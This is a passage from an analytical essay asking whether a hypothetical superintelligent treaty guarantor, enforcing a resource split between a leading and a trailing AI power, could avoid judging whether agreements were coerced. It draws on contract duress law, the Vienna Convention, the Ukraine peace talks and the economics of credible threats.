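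Perfect enforcement would make a coerced bargain permanent only if its terms had no end date. An agreement dividing distant galaxies would probably have no end date, because it resembles a sale more than a lease, and a leader that could dictate terms would ask for ownership.

Permanence also requires an enforcer that never fails. A guarantor with a 1 per cent chance of breaking down in any given century has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years and almost no chance of lasting a million. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 14,000 per century. A treaty might well not be strictly permanent, then. But 10,000 years is longer than all of recorded history, and the treaty's eventual failure would make no difference to anyone in the first few hundred generations.

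A breakdown might not help the follower anyway. The leader would have held 8,850 units to the follower's 1,150 for thousands of years, so it would be much better placed to seize the rest.

The guarantor could also misread the text. Storing many copies protects against accidents, and voting among them protects against random errors, but neither helps if every copy has the same gap in its instructions. If the treaty gives the leader "all unclaimed resources" and someone later discovers a resource nobody had imagined, every copy will have to interpret the same ambiguous phrase, and an error could favour either side.

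Finally, the leader might choose to be generous. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, a gift of 1,000 units from the leader would raise the follower's welfare about five times as much as it would lower the leader's. A leader that cared about the follower's welfare even a fifth as much as its own should be willing to make the gift. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps almost nobody would want to create a permanent institution whose goal they could not later change.

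This is probably the best reason to doubt that a coerced bargain would last forever, but it holds only if the leader wants to change the bargain. MacAskill argues that in some of the most important cases of lock-in, powerful people could change society but never do. In the past, such people have died, and their successors have often had other ideas. Advanced technology could let rulers live indefinitely or choose their successors' values. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

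The leader could also promise an ally never to soften the terms, either as a negotiating tactic or to protect the ally's share, and have the guarantor enforce that promise. If the leader's descendants later decided that the treaty was unjust, they would have no power to amend it.

### Buying back what one signed away

A supporter of the guarantor could reply that the two parties can always change a treaty together. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes letting a consensus of the major powers amend the watchman's duties or retire it altogether. The rules for doing so would not name the United States or China, because those countries might no longer matter in a century. Rules that named them could become like an old treaty that still gave great power to the Vatican.

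The reply is correct but incomplete. Enforcing a promise does not mean enforcing it against the wishes of the person it was made to. But a right to renegotiate by consent leaves the entitlement in place, so the follower must persuade the leader to give up something the leader already owns.

The American naval base at Guantánamo Bay shows how little the right to propose new terms can be worth. The United States leased the site in 1903, soon after its troops left Cuba. Under a 1934 treaty, the lease continues until both governments agree to end it or the Americans leave. Cuba's government says the lease was imposed on the country and has refused for decades to cash the rent cheques. Cuba has always been free to propose new terms, but it has had little to offer that the United States wanted more than the base.

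The worse the original bargain was for the follower, the harder it is for the follower to trade its way out. Suppose the follower wants a clause dropped, and the leader would agree in return for resources worth 2 per cent of what it owns. If the original split was 8,850 to 1,150 in the leader's favour, the leader would want 177 units, which is more than 15 per cent of everything the follower has. If the leader made a take-it-or-leave-it offer and the follower got only 3 units, the leader would want about 200 units, far more than the follower has.

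A reader of the night-watchman post commented on leaving the watchman's care. War is the last resort in geopolitics today, so if the watchman bans it, much depends on what happens when talks fail. The reader suggested that on Earth the fallback could be present property rights without war, but that the fallback is much harder to identify for unclaimed resources in space.

If the leader's treaty has already divided those resources, it stays in force when talks fail, which makes it the no-deal outcome in Nash's theory. Any transfer to the follower would leave the leader worse off than the treaty does, so the theory predicts no change when the only issue is how to divide the resources.

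The two powers could still make trades that help them both. If the follower cared most about nearby planets and the leader about distant galaxies, they could swap. They would also have good reason to replace a clause that turned out to waste resources. But they would be dividing only the new gain, so the follower could become somewhat better off without ever recovering what it lost because of the threat.

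### Heirs who never signed

Perfect enforcement would eventually hold people to terms that nobody living had accepted. A guarantor built to enforce Neyman's imaginary treaty of 1700, in which England swapped its parts of Canada for the Milky Way, would now hold some eight billion people to it. The Americans would have needed English permission to land on the Moon. The guarantor would also have had to decide who counted as England after it merged with Scotland into a new state in 1707.

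Nobody in the example makes a threat, and the other powers would probably have thought they were getting a good deal. Astronomers had known since Galileo that the Milky Way was made of stars, but nobody could reach them, while Canada had furs and fish. The bargain looks absurd now because people have learned what the galaxy might be worth. Today's governments know far more about space, but they may be almost as ignorant of what their descendants could do with it.

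Even if the signatories had known exactly what they were signing away, one could still object that they could not speak for later generations. An heir can usually refuse an inheritance that consists mostly of debts, but citizens cannot refuse the obligations of their state. British taxpayers were paying until 2015 for money that the government borrowed in the 1830s to compensate slave owners. Thomas Jefferson thought such burdens were wrong. He wrote to James Madison in 1789 that every law should expire after nineteen years, his estimate of the length of a generation, and that enforcing it for longer was an act of force.

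Applied strictly, Jefferson's principle would also cancel good agreements. Most of the treaties that fix Europe's borders have no living signatories, and few people would want to reopen them every nineteen years. People who inherit a reasonable agreement can see why it is worth keeping, but those who inherit an extorted one may have no reason to comply except that the guarantor enforces it. The heirs' lack of consent therefore matters much more when the terms are bad, as Gauthier's argument would suggest.

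The guarantor could ask each new generation whether it accepts the treaty, but this might not meet the objection. MacAskill expects that after AGI, people will be able to choose the preferences of the AI systems they create, and probably those of their children. The treaty might then require the follower to raise only citizens who approve of its terms. Every generation would sincerely accept the treaty, but its acceptance would not be evidence that the terms were fair.

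## Whether an enforcer can avoid judging consent

When someone says they signed an agreement under threat, judges ask what the threat was and what choice it left the signer before deciding whether to enforce the agreement. International lawyers ask similar questions about treaties. People who like the idea of a guarantor superintelligence because it would take no sides might hope that it could skip these questions.

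### How courts treat forced contracts

American lawyers usually start from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1981. The Restatement distinguishes physical force from threats. If someone grips another person's hand and drags the pen across the page, the victim has not agreed to anything, so there is no contract. RVCC's *Real Assent*, a textbook chapter, quotes the Restatement's description of such a victim as "a mere mechanical instrument".

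A person who signs because of a threat still makes a decision. CAUL's *Duress* quotes the Australian judge Michael McHugh, who wrote that the victim "knows only too well what he is doing". The contract therefore exists, but the victim can cancel it if the threat was improper and left no reasonable alternative. The victim can also keep it, and may lose the right to cancel by continuing to accept its benefits long after the threat has ended.

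Judges have to assess each part of this rule. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Duress by Threat* (2016) gives the example of a supplier that threatens to delay a delivery unless the buyer pays more. The buyer is not under duress if it can get identical goods from someone else. The victim must also have signed because of the threat, but it doesn't matter whether a braver person would have refused.

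Most of the difficulty comes from the word "improper". Under the Restatement, improper threats include threats to commit a crime, to have someone prosecuted and to bring a lawsuit in bad faith. They also include some threats of lawful acts, if the resulting terms are unfair and the act would hurt the victim without much benefit to the person threatening it. So a court may have to decide whether a bargain was fair before it can decide whether someone validly agreed to it.

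Elhauge discusses a 1902 case in which fishermen agreed in San Francisco to work a season in Alaska for $50 each plus 2 cents a salmon. Once there, they refused to work for less than $100. The company had put $150,000 into a cannery and could not find other crews in time, so it agreed. The court later refused to enforce the higher pay. The judges did not believe the fishermen's complaint that their nets were defective, but if it had been true, the agreement to pay more might well have been binding.

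A demand for money can be improper even if the victim owes it. Kiener and Patterson describe a 1954 California case in which a creditor threatened to bring criminal charges over an unrelated matter unless the debtor agreed to pay. The court held that this was duress whether or not the debt was genuine, because creditors should not use the criminal law to collect debts.

### How international law treats forced treaties

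For centuries, international lawyers thought that a treaty signed under threat was binding. The eighteenth-century jurist Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui, quoted in Rasmussen's *Lawful Ends to Unlawful Wars* (2025), argued that it had to be, because a state that could not rely on its enemy to keep a peace treaty would have no reason to negotiate one, and each side could be safe only by destroying the other.

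This view lost ground after states agreed to outlaw war, first in a pact of 1928 and then in the United Nations Charter. After Japan seized Manchuria, the League of Nations told its members in 1932 not to recognise any treaty brought about by such aggression. In 1938 the Munich Agreement required Czechoslovakia to give Germany the Sudetenland, which showed what a strong state could gain by threats alone if the resulting treaties were binding.

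The modern rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Under Article 51, a state's consent has no legal effect if it was obtained by threatening the state's representative. The usual example is Emil Hácha, the Czechoslovak president, whom Hitler and Göring bullied overnight in March 1939 until he signed his country over to Germany. Article 52 covers threats against the state itself, and voids any treaty "procured by" force, or by a threat of force, that the UN Charter forbids.

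A void treaty never binds anyone, so a coerced state cannot affirm it later, as the victim of a forced contract can. Two of the UN experts who worked on the rule, Gerald Fitzmaurice and Humphrey Waldock, would have let only the coerced state cancel the treaty. The final text followed a third, Hersch Lauterpacht, who thought it irrelevant whether the victim appeared to accept the treaty. Rasmussen explains that the stricter rule also protects other states, because would-be aggressors have less to gain from attacking anyone.

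Article 75 makes an exception for terms imposed on an aggressor, provided that the measures against it comply with the Charter. Someone applying these rules therefore has to decide which side used force unlawfully. Rasmussen examined 55 peace agreements made since 1945. An authoritative body, such as the UN Security Council or the International Court of Justice, had ruled that one side broke the ban on force in only 22 cases. In another 24, the use of force was plausibly unlawful, but Rasmussen had to make that judgement without a ruling.

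"Force" in Article 52 means armed force. At the conference that adopted the Convention, the Soviet bloc and many developing countries wanted the article to cover economic and political pressure as well, but most industrialised democracies objected. States constantly use aid, loans and tariffs to get treaties signed, so the broader rule would have let a government challenge almost any agreement it had made with a richer one. The conference kept the article narrow and condemned other kinds of pressure in a separate, non-binding declaration.

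The narrow rule leaves some hard cases. In early 2025 the United States linked its help in securing peace in Ukraine to a deal over Ukrainian minerals. This raised the question, discussed in an article in Just Security, of whether the Americans were obtaining a treaty by force when the force was Russia's. Private law usually does not treat an agreement as coerced when the threat came from a third party. Kiener and Patterson cite a lawsuit over a Picasso painting that a Jewish couple sold in 1938 to pay for their escape from Fascist Italy. In 2018 a New York court refused to undo the sale because the buyers had not caused the danger.

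### Whether a peace imposed on Ukraine would be valid

Lawyers are debating a current case, the talks to end the war in Ukraine. In Abu Dhabi in November 2026, Russia still wanted Ukraine to withdraw from the rest of the Donbas and two other regions, according to The Irish Times' *US envoys to meet Putin and Zelenskiy after peace talks end* (2026). Ukraine says this would be capitulation. The White House wants a deal by early January, according to Meduza's *European official fears Ukraine may have to make major concessions* (2026), but by early December officials had announced no date for another round of talks, according to Fakti.bg's *Witkoff*.

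There is no close precedent. Rasmussen found no peace treaty between 1945 and the start of the Russo-Ukrainian conflict that formally transferred territory from a victim to an aggressor. No international body has used Article 52 to invalidate any agreement in the study.

The dispute is mainly about the words "procured by". Rasmussen argues that the force must be a fairly direct cause of the treaty. If the two sides negotiated on reasonably equal terms long after a lasting ceasefire, the treaty might be valid even though the invasion had led to it. But a treaty in which Ukraine gave up land to stop the attack would be void. Maksym Vishchyk, a lawyer quoted in the Kyiv Post, similarly thinks such a deal would exist only on paper.

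*Red lines in a grey zone*, a 2026 post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, argues for a much stricter test, under which a treaty is void only if the victim was too powerless to resist signing it. Ukraine has already turned down some proposed terms, which suggests it still has a choice. The post also warns against inferring coercion from harsh terms alone, since this assumes what it is meant to prove. Völkerrechtsblog, a German legal blog, makes the related point that a treaty trades one obligation for another, so nobody can judge a single concession by itself.

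The warning about harsh terms is fair, but the higher bar for coercion is hard to defend as an account of consent. A highwayman's victim can also refuse, and a victim who has talked him down from a purse and a watch to the purse alone still hasn't consented to give up the purse. To find duress, contract law requires only that the victim had no reasonable alternative. A better argument for the higher bar is that wars have to end somehow, but that is a reason to enforce some coerced treaties and doesn't make them voluntary.

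The Security Council might settle whether a treaty is valid. Verfassungsblog's *Territorial Concessions to the Aggressor* (2025) argues that the Council can validate a treaty that Article 52 would otherwise make void. Because Russia has a veto, the Council could not declare a treaty void over Russia's opposition, but it could approve one that Russia liked if no other permanent member objected.

### Why a guarantor would face the same question

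The case for thinking that a guarantor must judge consent is short:

1. The guarantor enforces only voluntary agreements.
2. A signature does not show that an agreement is voluntary.
3. So the guarantor must find out how each side came to sign, and must judge whether this made the agreement involuntary.

The first premise makes the proposal attractive, because the guarantor seems not to need any opinions about what people should want. The second premise follows from the leader's treaty, which has the same text and signatures whether the leader gave a forecast or threatened a blockade.

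An enforcer cannot determine whether a party consented by investigating the facts alone. Russia and Ukraine could agree on exactly which troops were where on the day of signing and still disagree about whether Ukraine had consented.

Diplomats often avoid this question. EJIL: Talk! describes how they leave a document's legal status vague, postpone the hardest issue, or settle who will control a territory without saying who owns it. For example, Ukraine might stop fighting for a region without recognising it as Russian, and could still hope to recover it in fifty years. A perfect enforcer would make this much harder, because it would have to act one way or the other. If it kept Ukraine out of the region for ever, Russia would have nearly everything that ownership could give it. If it did not, the agreement would give Russia little security.

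The argument does not show that the guarantor must do the judging itself, or do it often. A supporter could also give up the first premise and let the guarantor enforce involuntary agreements.

### Counting every signature

A guarantor could treat any signed agreement as binding. This would be predictable, and nobody could escape a promise by claiming years later to have been frightened. This was roughly the rule for treaties until the twentieth century, and Burlamaqui made a serious case for it. A follower that is losing a war can secure peace only if the leader can rely on the follower's promise.

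The guarantor would still have to decide what counts as a signature. The leader's agents might forge one, or they might install a puppet president who signs willingly. They might also take control of the AI system that handles the follower's diplomacy and have it send an acceptance that no official approved. If the guarantor counts all of these as signatures, the leader can accept its own terms on the follower's behalf. If the guarantor rejects them, it is already judging how the follower's consent came about.

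The guarantor could ask only whether someone with authority really performed the act of signing. This rule is workable and resembles the Restatement's treatment of a signature made by physically forcing someone's hand. It still requires a view of who may speak for a country, as the case of the puppet president shows. But in most cases the facts would be clear enough, and the guarantor would not need a theory of improper pressure.

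An enforcer that doesn't judge consent would enforce treaties signed at gunpoint, which would predictably favour states that are good at making threats. Such a state could turn each threat into a permanent gain, as Germany tried to do at Munich. Burlamaqui's defence of these treaties fails here because it assumes that nobody can stop the attack, so the victim has to make concessions for peace. A guarantor strong enough to enforce the treaty against both sides could usually stop the attack, so if it only enforces the concessions, it is choosing to help the attacker.

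### Leaving the question to a court or panel

The guarantor might enforce whatever agreements another body declares valid. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests a similar approach to ambiguities in the watchman's rules. People, AI systems, or people with AI advisers could resolve them, or the watchman could simulate a panel and do what its members would have agreed on.

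A guarantor would improve on the present system. If a state says it signed a treaty under threat, the Vienna Convention provides for a conciliation commission whose recommendations are not binding. Rasmussen points out that if victims had to use this procedure, the coercing state could block any finding against it by refusing to take part. A guarantor could make that state appear before the commission and accept the result.

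But panels can be coerced too. If the leader threatened the judges' families, the guarantor would have to decide whether their verdict counted, just as it would have had to decide whether the follower's consent counted. It would also need a rule for the time before the verdict, because enforcing the treaty in the meantime favours the leader and suspending it favours the follower. Rasmussen suggests that human governments should each be free to refuse to recognise a suspect treaty straight away, but should have no duty to do so until an authoritative body has ruled. This works when many governments can each take their own view, but there would be only one guarantor.

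Simulating the panel would protect it from threats, but then the guarantor would be doing the judging. Someone has to choose which people to simulate, what to tell them and how long to let them argue, and different choices could produce different verdicts. A more basic doubt, raised by a reader of the post, is that powerful states may not want a judge. They have rarely deferred to the fairly impartial human judges who already exist, so a better one might not help much.

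### Enforcing only the clauses that the parties wrote

The two powers could decide for themselves what counts as coercion. They might write into their treaty that it lapses if either side blockaded or attacked the other in the year before signing. The guarantor would then have to check whether a blockade or attack took place, but would not have to judge whether it was coercive.

This works well between equals, but a follower under threat signs whatever text the leader puts in front of it. The leader would leave out the clause about blockades and might add a sentence declaring that the follower signs freely and gives up any right to complain. If the guarantor accepts that sentence, it is back to treating every signature as valid. If it ignores the sentence because the follower had no choice, it has judged consent, which the clauses were meant to let it avoid.

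The powers would do better to agree on a list of forbidden pressures early, while neither knows which of them will be ahead. The guarantor could apply that list to all their later treaties and disregard any clause that waives it. It would still be enforcing a judgement about coercion, but one the parties had made themselves when neither could easily bully the other. The list would not cover every case. It might forbid blockades without making clear whether a ban on selling chips is one, and whichever power pulled ahead could look for kinds of pressure that nobody had thought to include.

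The guarantor would also have to treat the early agreement as valid. If one side later claimed that it had signed that agreement under pressure, the list could not settle the dispute, because the list would get its authority from the same agreement.

### Stopping threats before anyone signs

A guarantor could make coercion impossible instead of examining treaties afterwards. If it blocked every invasion and missile, "sign or we bomb you" would be an empty threat, and the guarantor would not have to inspect the resulting treaty. This is probably the best of these approaches against the crudest threats.

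Avoiding judgements about consent becomes difficult once the watchman tries to prevent other kinds of pressure. In Neyman's example of extortion, America threatens to publish a lot of drawings of Muhammad unless some Muslim countries sign a deal. Americans may lawfully draw what they like, so the watchman could not simply ban the drawings. It would have to object to their use as a bargaining tool, which is a judgement about how people may seek consent. Even what counts as an "attack" is open to dispute. One reader asked what the watchman would do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. Whether that is an invasion depends on who has the right to police Taiwan.

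Even if nobody disputed what a ban on war meant, the ban would also change the terms of every later treaty, because something else would have to replace war as the last resort, as another reader noted. The race between the leader and the follower shows how much can depend on what replaces it.

Suppose again that the leader is certain to win the race but the follower can still attack. Nash's rule then gives the follower about 2,550 of the 10,000 units. Now suppose a guarantor bans war and protects what each side already has, but lets the leader keep racing and claim whatever it reaches first. Without a deal, the follower keeps its 10 units and the leader gets the other 9,990, so the leader has nothing to gain from a treaty. But if the guarantor also stops both sides from claiming new resources until they agree, each has only 10 units without a deal, and the predicted split is even.

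| What the guarantor bans before there is a treaty | No deal is worth, to the leader | No deal is worth, to the follower | Predicted split (leader to follower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 910 | 5.5 | 7,450 to 2,550 |
| War | 9,990 | 10 | 9,990 to 10 |
| War, and claims to new resources without agreement | 10 | 10 | 5,000 to 5,000 |

The figures come from the same simple model as before and should not be taken literally. But the follower gets anywhere from 10 to 5,000 units across these cases, even though the leader never makes an improper threat and the guarantor never judges whether a signature was coerced. Whoever sets the rules for what states may do while they have no treaty therefore largely determines what the treaty will contain.

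Both powers would foresee this. The follower would resist a ban on war alone, since it could expect 2,550 units without one, and the leader would resist the wider ban for the same kind of reason. The reader who raised the point thought that a compromise might be possible if peace was valuable enough, but that the powers might first have to answer some very hard questions. A founding agreement that banned war and divided the resources 7,450 to 2,550 would meet both objections, but it would settle the question that Neyman hoped people could put off until they were wiser.

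### When judging turns into governing

People who wanted a guarantor to stay out of policy have good reason to worry if it has to judge consent. It can't decide whether a refusal to sell chips is coercion without deciding whether the follower had a right to buy them, which is a question of trade policy. If the leader bargains with its claim to distant galaxies, the guarantor must decide whether arriving first makes them the leader's property, and that decision would allocate much of the future's resources.

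The guarantor's opinions would affect even treaties it never examined. A follower that expected the guarantor to cancel any treaty giving the follower less than 3,000 units would refuse to accept less, and the leader would know this. Most treaties would therefore end up close to the guarantor's idea of fairness.

Ordinary courts face the same problem. Kiener and Patterson report a concern that when judges ask which lawful threats are improper, they start to rely on their own moral and economic views instead of the principles of contract law. A legislature can overrule a court that goes too far, but there might be nobody who can overrule a guarantor.

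Kiener and Patterson argue that judges should look at how a party sought consent instead of whether the terms were fair. They draw on the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf, who held that someone who gets a promise by wronging the other person is unfit to claim anything under it. This seems a better question for a guarantor too, because it doesn't require an opinion about how the galaxies should be divided. It does require some agreed norms for how negotiators may treat each other. These norms vary with the setting, according to Kiener and Patterson, and two powers racing to build a superintelligence have hardly any.

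The worry about policy is a good argument for giving the guarantor a narrow test, under which it could refuse only treaties that one side obtained by unlawful armed force or the threat of it. States already accept that rule in principle, and applying it would require far fewer disputed judgments than a general test of fairness. The guarantor would still have to decide who the aggressor was, and the leader would presumably turn to embargoes and other pressure that the test allowed. Enforcing the resulting treaties would favour states that can apply such pressure, so the narrow test is still a policy choice, though it may be a tolerable one and safer than letting a machine decide what is fair.

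### What greater intelligence could settle

A superintelligence would be much better than a human court at some parts of judging consent. It could probably have found out whether the Alaskan fishermen's nets were defective. By examining the records of the leader's AI systems and modelling its government, it might work out whether the leader would have kept racing if unable to make threats. It could assess what other options the follower had and whether its officials understood what they were signing.

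Even these questions sometimes have no definite answer. The leader's cabinet might have been so closely divided that nobody could say what it would have done. If the guarantor found a 60 per cent chance that the race would have gone ahead anyway, someone would still have to decide how sure the guarantor must be before enforcing the treaty.

Better information would resolve only part of the dispute over Ukraine. According to EJIL: Talk!, lawyers disagree both about the facts and about what Article 52 means. Even if a superintelligence established exactly how free Ukraine was to refuse a particular treaty, lawyers who accepted its findings could still reach opposite conclusions, because some think a treaty is void if force significantly influenced it, while others think the victim must have been helpless.

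Disagreements about what each side was owed are more fundamental, because they can persist even when neither side is mistaken about what happened or what would have happened. The leader may believe that unclaimed resources belong to whoever reaches them first, while the follower believes that they belong to everyone. A superintelligence could help by pointing out contradictions in their views or by predicting what most people would think after long reflection. If there are moral truths, it might even know them better than anyone else.

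The two powers would have built the guarantor to enforce their agreements, and neither would have promised to accept its moral discoveries. Suppose it announced that the follower had a right to half of everything, and the leader studied its reasons and was not convinced. The guarantor could then overrule the leader, which would mean choosing the leader's policy for it, or fall back on a standard both powers had accepted earlier, if one existed.

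## Whether voiding coerced agreements helps the weaker party

Even if a guarantor could reliably identify coerced treaties, refusing to enforce them, as courts do with contracts under the doctrine of duress, could hurt the weaker party. That party signed because it expected something worse if it refused. If its signature can't bind it, it may get the worse outcome instead.

### Promises made from fear

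Hobbes, in *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), argued that promises made out of fear are binding where there is no government. A man who promises an enemy a ransom for his life must pay it, and a weaker prince who accepts a bad peace from a stronger one must keep it. Both have received something valuable, and no law forbids them to keep their promises. The fear that made the prince sign doesn't excuse him, because it didn't stop him from promising, but he may go back to war if he later has some new and just cause for fear.

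Enforcing a coerced promise can help the frightened party, harsh as it sounds. In a later chapter, *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, Hobbes compares two captives. One is in chains, owes his captor nothing and may kill him to escape. The other has promised to serve and not to run away, so his captor lets him walk about freely. If such promises were not binding, a sensible captor would keep every captive in chains.

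The economist David Friedman writes in *Should Contracts Made Under Duress be Enforceable?* that a few hundred years ago, captors often let prisoners of war live unguarded if they gave their word not to escape. Some prisoners even went home after promising not to fight again until the two sides had arranged an exchange. A mugger's victim who has no cash is less fortunate. He would gladly write a cheque for $100 to save his life, but the mugger knows he would stop the payment.

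Enforceable cheques would also make mugging more profitable and so more common. Friedman argues that the right rule depends on how much enforcement increases the number of threats and how much it reduces the harm each one does. Suppose there are 10 threats a year and each does 100 units of harm. If enforcement cut the harm to 40 units per threat, victims as a group would gain as long as there were fewer than 25 threats a year. Friedman thinks enforcement would fail this test for muggings but pass it for prisoners' promises, which made war less harmful but probably not much more common.

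Hobbes thought that even a promise to pay a thief was binding until the civil law released the victim. The weaker prince in his example has no such law to appeal to. A guarantor could supply one, so Hobbes's argument applies most directly before a guarantor exists and does not settle what a guarantor should do.

### A seller whose costs have risen

*The Law of Duress and the Economics of Credible Threats* (Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, 2003) uses a model to show how voiding a coerced agreement can hurt the person it is meant to protect. Suppose a seller has agreed to deliver, for 100, something worth 200 to the buyer. Before delivery, the seller's costs rise to 150, so it would lose 50 by keeping its promise. Breaking the contract would cost it only 30 and leave the buyer with 40 instead of the full compensation of 100, because lawsuits are slow and expensive and the seller may be unable to pay.

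| Outcome | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery at the old price of 100 | −50 | 100 |
| Breach | −30 | 40 |
| Delivery at 120 | −30 | 80 |
| Delivery at 140 | −10 | 60 |
| Delivery at 160 | 10 | 40 |

The seller threatens not to deliver unless the buyer pays more. The threat is credible because delivering at the old price would cost the seller more than breach. In general, the condition is

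C − p > D

where C is the seller's new cost, p is the old price and D is what breach costs the seller. Here 50 is greater than 30.

Any new price between 120 and 160 leaves both sides better off than breach. But if courts will not enforce the new price, the buyer can agree to it, take delivery and then refuse to pay the extra. The seller foresees this and breaks the contract. The buyer then gets 40 instead of the 60 it would have had by paying 140. It would have much preferred delivery at the old price, but the seller would not have delivered at that price.

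Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar argue that courts make this mistake by asking whether the buyer had a reasonable alternative. A buyer with a good alternative would have refused to pay more, so the test mostly picks out the buyers who most needed the new agreement. In one case, a company that made castings for car brakes was losing money and threatened to close unless its customer, Kelsey-Hayes, paid 30 per cent more. A month later it demanded another 30 per cent. Kelsey-Hayes agreed both times but then refused to pay the increases. In 1990 a court sided with Kelsey-Hayes because it had no other way to get the parts in time. But the supplier's board had already decided to close, and the company shut down when the contract ended. If the supplier had expected to lose in court, it would probably have closed at once, and Kelsey-Hayes could not have supplied the carmakers.

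The model does not support enforcing every demand, because the buyer often can't see the seller's costs. If they are still 80, the seller makes 20 by delivering and loses 30 by breaking the contract, so its threat is a bluff. Suppose courts enforce every increase, and a price of 120 would satisfy the seller whether or not its costs have risen. The buyer should then pay if it thinks the chance that costs have risen is above one in three, and refuse if it thinks the chance is lower. It will sometimes pay a bluffer and sometimes lose a delivery it needed.

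Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar therefore argue that courts should enforce the new price only if the threat was credible. The buyer could then agree to any demand and sue later, so a seller would have no reason to bluff. They argue that this rule still works if courts make some mistakes. If a court fails to recognise one genuine cost increase in five, an honest seller has to ask for at least 125 instead of 120 to make up for the risk.

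### The war and the race

A guarantor with perfect enforcement would never face this exact problem, because it would make the seller deliver. But the leader breaks no agreement by racing, and no court will compensate the follower if it loses. The danger in the model is therefore greatest before the parties sign anything the guarantor could enforce.

Friedman, like Burlamaqui, thinks that if a victor could not rely on a surrender signed under fire, it might fight on until it had destroyed the loser. A guarantor that could stop the war would remove this danger, but not if its instructions cover only agreements or its builders will switch it on only after the fighting ends.

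The follower is in a similar position. If the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning, it should agree to a split of about 8,850 units to 1,150. But if the guarantor will not enforce any treaty signed by a power that is losing a race, the leader can't rely on the follower's promises, so it keeps racing. The rule is meant to protect the follower from an unequal bargain, but it leaves the follower with a gamble worth about 2.5 units to it instead of the 1,150 units it would have received.

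Giving the follower a right to cancel the treaty would do the same damage, because a leader that expected the follower to cancel would not slow down in return for its signature. The follower might even ask the guarantor to take the right away.

### Lowering the price instead of voiding the deal

The seller would in fact refuse to deliver for 100, but it doesn't need 160, just as the foundry didn't need 75 cents. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar suggest that a court could uphold the new agreement but cap the price at 130. The seller would then lose 20, which is better than losing 30 by breach, and the buyer would gain 70. If the court misjudged the seller's costs and set the cap at 115, the seller would breach.

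The buyer may be able to protect itself by offering to pay exactly what the seller needs to break even, if a court will enforce that offer. The seller then cannot credibly threaten the buyer to get more.

A guarantor could likewise refuse to enforce any treaty that gave the follower less than 3,000 units. This minimum can help a follower that is somewhat behind but hurt one that is far behind. A leader with a 90 per cent chance of winning would still prefer the remaining 7,000 units to racing, which is worth only 3,981 to it, and the follower would gain 1,850 units over the split that Nash's rule predicts. But a leader with a 99 per cent chance of winning would insist on at least 9,120 units, so it would keep racing, and the follower would lose the 150 units it could otherwise have had.

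To set the limit well, the guarantor would have to know the minimum the leader would accept, and the leader would have every reason to exaggerate it.

### Threats that exist only because they pay

Elhauge objects that the credibility test starts from too late a point. It depends on what the threatener would do after making the threat, but making the threat may be what gives the threatener a reason to carry it out.

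Suppose the seller's costs are still 80, but it withholds delivery one day at a time, like Elhauge's supplier of parts. Each day costs the seller 1 and the buyer 10, so the buyer soon agrees to pay 140. The seller's threat to wait another day is credible, so courts applying the test would enforce the price of 140. If courts instead refused to enforce the increase, the seller would gain nothing by delaying and would deliver on time, and the buyer would gain 100 instead of 60.

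A threatener may also do something unprofitable to build a reputation that will help it extract money from later victims. Elhauge points out that this makes the credibility test circular. The threats are credible if courts enforce the resulting agreements and empty if they don't, because the reputation is only worth having if the agreements are enforced. The test therefore supports whichever rule the courts adopt. It would be circular for a guarantor too, because the guarantor's rule would help determine which threats were credible.

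Unlikely threats can work too. In Elhauge's example, someone holds a gun to a person's head and demands a change to a contract. Even if there is only a 1 per cent chance that the threatener is irrational enough to shoot, the victim will sensibly sign. A state with a terrible weapon might get a treaty in the same way, even if its rival doesn't think the state would probably use the weapon.

Elhauge's solution is never to enforce an agreement obtained by a contrived threat, so that nobody has a reason to make such a threat. He agrees with Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar about the seller whose costs have really risen to 150, but not about sellers that would have delivered if they couldn't make threats. Elhauge seems right about those sellers. In their later article *Credible Coercion*, Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar accept that relief can help the coerced party if it deters threats, so much of the remaining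 dispute is about how often it would.

### Paying to become more frightening

A party can also spend money to make a threat credible. Suppose the seller's costs have risen only to 125. It would lose 25 by delivering and 30 by breaking the contract, so it would deliver. If it deliberately wastes another 10, it would lose 35 by delivering, so its threat to break the contract becomes credible and it can demand a price as high as 160.

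Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar accept that this weakens the case for their rule, and suggest that courts refuse to enforce the new price if they can tell that the seller inflated its own costs. Seidenfeld and Mungan (2015), in *Investments to Make Threats Credible, Rent-Seeking, and Duress*, base a general test on this idea. They argue that the victim should be able to cancel a commitment if the other side obtained it by investing in a threat solely to transfer wealth to itself. Economists call such investment "rent-seeking" because it aims to capture existing wealth instead of creating more.

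A leader that doubled its spending on data centres only to frighten the follower would fail this test, but one that wanted the data centres anyway would pass, even though its success left the follower desperate. In *Duress as Rent Seeking*, Seidenfeld and Mungan (2014) contrast their view with that of the economist Steven Shavell, who thought a threat wrongful if it exploited a monopoly that the threatener had created by its own harmful conduct. Under Shavell's view, a threat by the second leader might also be wrongful, if racing counts as harmful conduct. Seidenfeld and Mungan make an exception for ordinary haggling. Someone who turns down a profitable offer to get a better one is technically rent-seeking, but haggling is the least wasteful way to find out whether a deal is worth making.

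Bayern (2015), in *The Limitations of Economic Reasoning in Analyzing Duress*, doubts that courts could apply the test. Suppose a homeowner threatens to plant trees that his neighbour would hate, and the neighbour pays him not to. The payment is legitimate if the homeowner likes trees and duress if he doesn't. But he can always claim to like them, and a court would struggle to prove otherwise. A superintelligence might do better, but a homeowner who really enjoys hurting his neighbour would still pass the test, because he gets something of value from planting the trees. By the same reasoning, a leader that wanted to dominate the follower for its own sake would have a better claim to its treaty than one that only wanted resources.

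Bayern also notes that the test would forbid strikes, because workers who stop work usually hope to gain only by making their employer pay. Weak parties sometimes depend on threats that they would have no reason to carry out except to put pressure on the other side. A guarantor that voided every agreement produced by such threats would take bargaining power away from some of the people it was trying to protect.

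### What a certain rule would deter

Courts void some coerced agreements but miss many others. If making a contrived threat costs 4 and success brings 40, the expected profit is

(1 − q) × 40 − 4

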